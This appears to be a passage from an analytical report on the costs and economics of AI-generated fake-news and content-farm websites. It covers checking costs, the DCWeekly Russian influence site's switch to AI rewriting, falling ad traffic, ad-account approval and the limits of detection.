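Generating text has probably become even cheaper since then. LMMarketCap's *AI API Pricing Comparison* lists small models from OpenAI and Anthropic at $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.25 per million written, for work that doesn't need an immediate response. A token is a short piece of text, usually part of a word. A 700-token article based on 1,500 tokens of instructions and source material would cost about a fortieth of a cent. A hundred such articles a day would cost about 75 cents a month.

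More elaborate content costs more. DoubleVerify put the cost of the AutoBait network's illustrated slideshows at up to $2.25 each, and at that price $300 a month would pay for only four or five a day. CounterCloud, an experimental system that used ChatGPT to write several versions of each opposing article, cost just under $400 a month to run, according to IT World Canada.

### The cost of checking what AI writes

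An operator who wants to avoid absurd articles has to pay someone to check them. Musser modelled this cost for social media posts in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). If a worker earning $6 an hour writes 15 posts an hour, each post costs 40 cents. If the same worker can check 90 AI drafts an hour, checking costs about 7 cents per draft, and the model adds about a cent. If three in four drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 10 cents, roughly three-quarters less than a post the worker writes.

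Musser used wages and workloads reported for Russian operations to estimate that AI starts to save money once about one draft in four is usable, and that a highly reliable model could cut costs by up to 70%. A 70% saving would reduce the $300 content bill to $90, not $3. The commercial site would then break even in about 15 days. The sponsor could run about 26 sites if each lasted a month. If each lasted half a month, it could run 17, the same number as before AI. So whether faster removal can cancel out the effect of AI depends partly on how much checking the operator does.

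Musser took wages from a few press reports and used studies of code-writing to estimate how much faster checking is than writing. The estimates are also for short posts written with 2023 models. Output from current models probably needs less checking, but a long news article has more room for mistakes than a post.

The $300 figure is also too high for many operators in 2016. Boris and Burim copied their articles, so their content was already cheap. AI saves the most money for operators who, like Arsov, used to pay writers.

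### DCWeekly before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles word for word from a few sources, mainly RT and The Gateway Pundit, an American far-right site. From 20 September it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the change because the model sometimes left notes in the published text, including one that described the desired tone as critical of US support for Ukraine.

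The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before. The comparison leaves out the two months just before the switch, when output had dropped, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. Something else, such as the number of staff, may also have changed in September. But the increase is striking because copying was already quick and cheap. AI also seems to have helped the operators choose stories, since some leaked notes included importance scores for articles.

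The site also covered a wider range of subjects, although the main measure of this is doubtful. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each article mixed different topics, and the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But the score would also rise if individual articles became less focused, and it would not rise if the site added new subjects in separate, focused articles. The change of sources is better evidence of a wider range.

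AI did not make the articles noticeably more or less persuasive. Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten published before the site's switch to AI and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles, which people had written, often for established partisan outlets, were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The researchers paid people to read the articles, so the survey could not measure how many would have read them otherwise.

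The site helped to spread just over a dozen invented stories. Its thousands of other articles were probably background that made it look like a real news site. One invented story, that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, reached tens of thousands of social media users, and members of the US Congress repeated it. AI made the background cheaper to produce, but the operators still had to invent a few stories that people would want to share.

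The BBC exposed the operation in December 2023. Within months, several similar sites appeared, posing as newspapers from other American cities. This suggests that replacements were cheap, but the study has no figures for the operation's costs or the new sites' readership.

### Readers are harder to get

Earning $600 a month takes about 860,000 page views at the Global Disinformation Index's assumed rate of $0.70 per thousand, or about 214,000 at its highest rate, $2.80. A new site is unlikely to get that many views from $100 of promotion. At the price Burim paid to build his Facebook page, $100 would attract about 500 members a month.

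If promotion cost $450 a month instead of $100, the AI site would take about six weeks to break even, and the site with paid writers never would.

Publishers of all kinds now get fewer readers from Google, because its AI summaries often answer the question. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) cites a finding by Chapekis and Lieb that users click through to a page in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. They click a link inside the summary in only 1%. The publisher Ziff Davis lost 37% of its Google traffic (Rijo, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*, 2026). To get readers back, publishers spent $113 million on search ads in July 2026, almost four times as much as three years earlier (Rijo, *Publishers spent $113m in one month buying back their search traffic*).

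Small operators have the same problem. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. From 2024, people who ran websites for ad income complained that they were earning less and blamed chatbots and Google's summaries. Many responded by using AI to publish more, but they still did a lot of manual work to avoid poor search rankings. These complaints are evidence of falling income in a saturated market, as in the fourth row of the break-even table, though forum members who are doing well have good reason not to say so.

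Some operators are trying to get chatbots to cite their pages. One forum member claimed to own more than 30% of the sources that ChatGPT used on one subject, but said this had not yet brought any traffic. A commercial operator earns nothing from ads when a chatbot repeats an article to someone who never visits the site. A sponsored operator may be satisfied, because the message still reached someone. The shift from search to chatbots could therefore hurt commercial operators while helping sponsored ones.

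Cheap sites could also make a false story look better supported. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* found that an average of 22.4 publishers reported each news fact cited in its data. A sponsor with 33 sites could imitate that agreement, but nobody seems to have tested whether this would fool a chatbot.

### Trusted addresses and approved accounts

Some operators, such as Brown Brothers Media, gain readers by buying an established site. The model's $200 set-up cost is for a new address without an established reputation. An operator who has paid thousands of dollars for an old title loses much more when Google removes it, so cut-offs should deter these operators more than those who start new sites.

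An ad account is harder to get than a website because someone has to approve it. The Wall Street Journal journalist thought his site would need a few weeks to start earning money from ads. Waiting costs little, but it lengthens the time a site must survive. A two-week wait would raise the AI site's threshold from 12 days to 26, even if the operator spent nothing in the meantime.

But AI can help a site win approval. A forum member quoted by Hughes and colleagues said an ad network would reject a site that only listed local doctors, because it had too little text. A language model could turn the same list into hundreds of pages of text. The developer of the Wall Street Journal site also offered, for an extra fee, to submit it to Google for approval.

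There seems to be no published estimate of what identity checks on payees cost operators, so the extra $300 in the model is a guess. The checks would also be much less effective if one approved person could collect the money for many sites. If 20 sites shared the $300, each would pay only $15 more and break even in about 13 days. *Who Funds Misinformation?* found that the owners of fake-news sites often run other kinds of sites too, and an owner could use a harmless recipe site to get an account approved. Ad networks would need to approve each site separately, or close all of an owner's sites when one breaks the rules.

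Dark pools let a site avoid approval altogether. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) found 93 pools that contained fake-news sites and whose members' average popularity rank was in the top 20,000.

Operators may soon be able to earn money without human readers. Cloudflare and Amazon have both built systems that let publishers charge AI companies when their programs read the publishers' pages, according to *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*. An AI content farm that joined one of these systems could sell its articles directly to chatbot companies, unless Cloudflare, Amazon or the buyers refused to deal with it.

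By contrast, accounts with AI companies are easy to replace. Musser assumed that replacing a lost account would take a worker between half an hour and two hours, at an average cost of about $7. If a freely downloadable model worked 90% as well as the company's own, even ideal monitoring by an AI company would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, or 2.5 cents a post.

### Does AI also speed up detection?

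AI has removed one easy way to detect these sites. Before DCWeekly adopted AI, anyone could paste a sentence from it into a search engine and find the original. Afterwards, such searches found nothing, and Wack and colleagues had to match articles by their pictures, facts and dates. But AI can leave other traces, such as the stray notes and instructions on the DCWeekly and AutoBait sites. Careful operators can remove these automatically.

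Checking sites has also become cheaper. At the prices LMMarketCap lists, an ad network could have a small model read 100 articles of 1,000 tokens from each of 100,000 sites for about $500, plus a small amount for the model's output, so cost is not a good reason for a large network to leave its publishers unchecked.

False alarms are a more serious obstacle. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) describes a way to detect websites written mostly by AI, but lists false positives and sites that mix human and AI writing as unsolved problems. Suppose 5,000 of those 100,000 sites are AI content farms, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 4,750 farms and 950 other sites, so one in six flagged sites would be a mistake. Reviewing each case or hearing appeals would cost far more than $500. The detector also would not show whether an article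 was false, and many honest publishers now use AI.

Nobody seems to have measured whether ad networks or hosts drop AI sites sooner than they dropped older fake-news sites. The BBC exposed DCWeekly about three months after the site adopted AI, but Wack and colleagues do not suggest that AI led to its discovery. In the model, providers would have to remove AI sites within 12 days to cancel out the savings on content, and DCWeekly's exposure took much longer than that.
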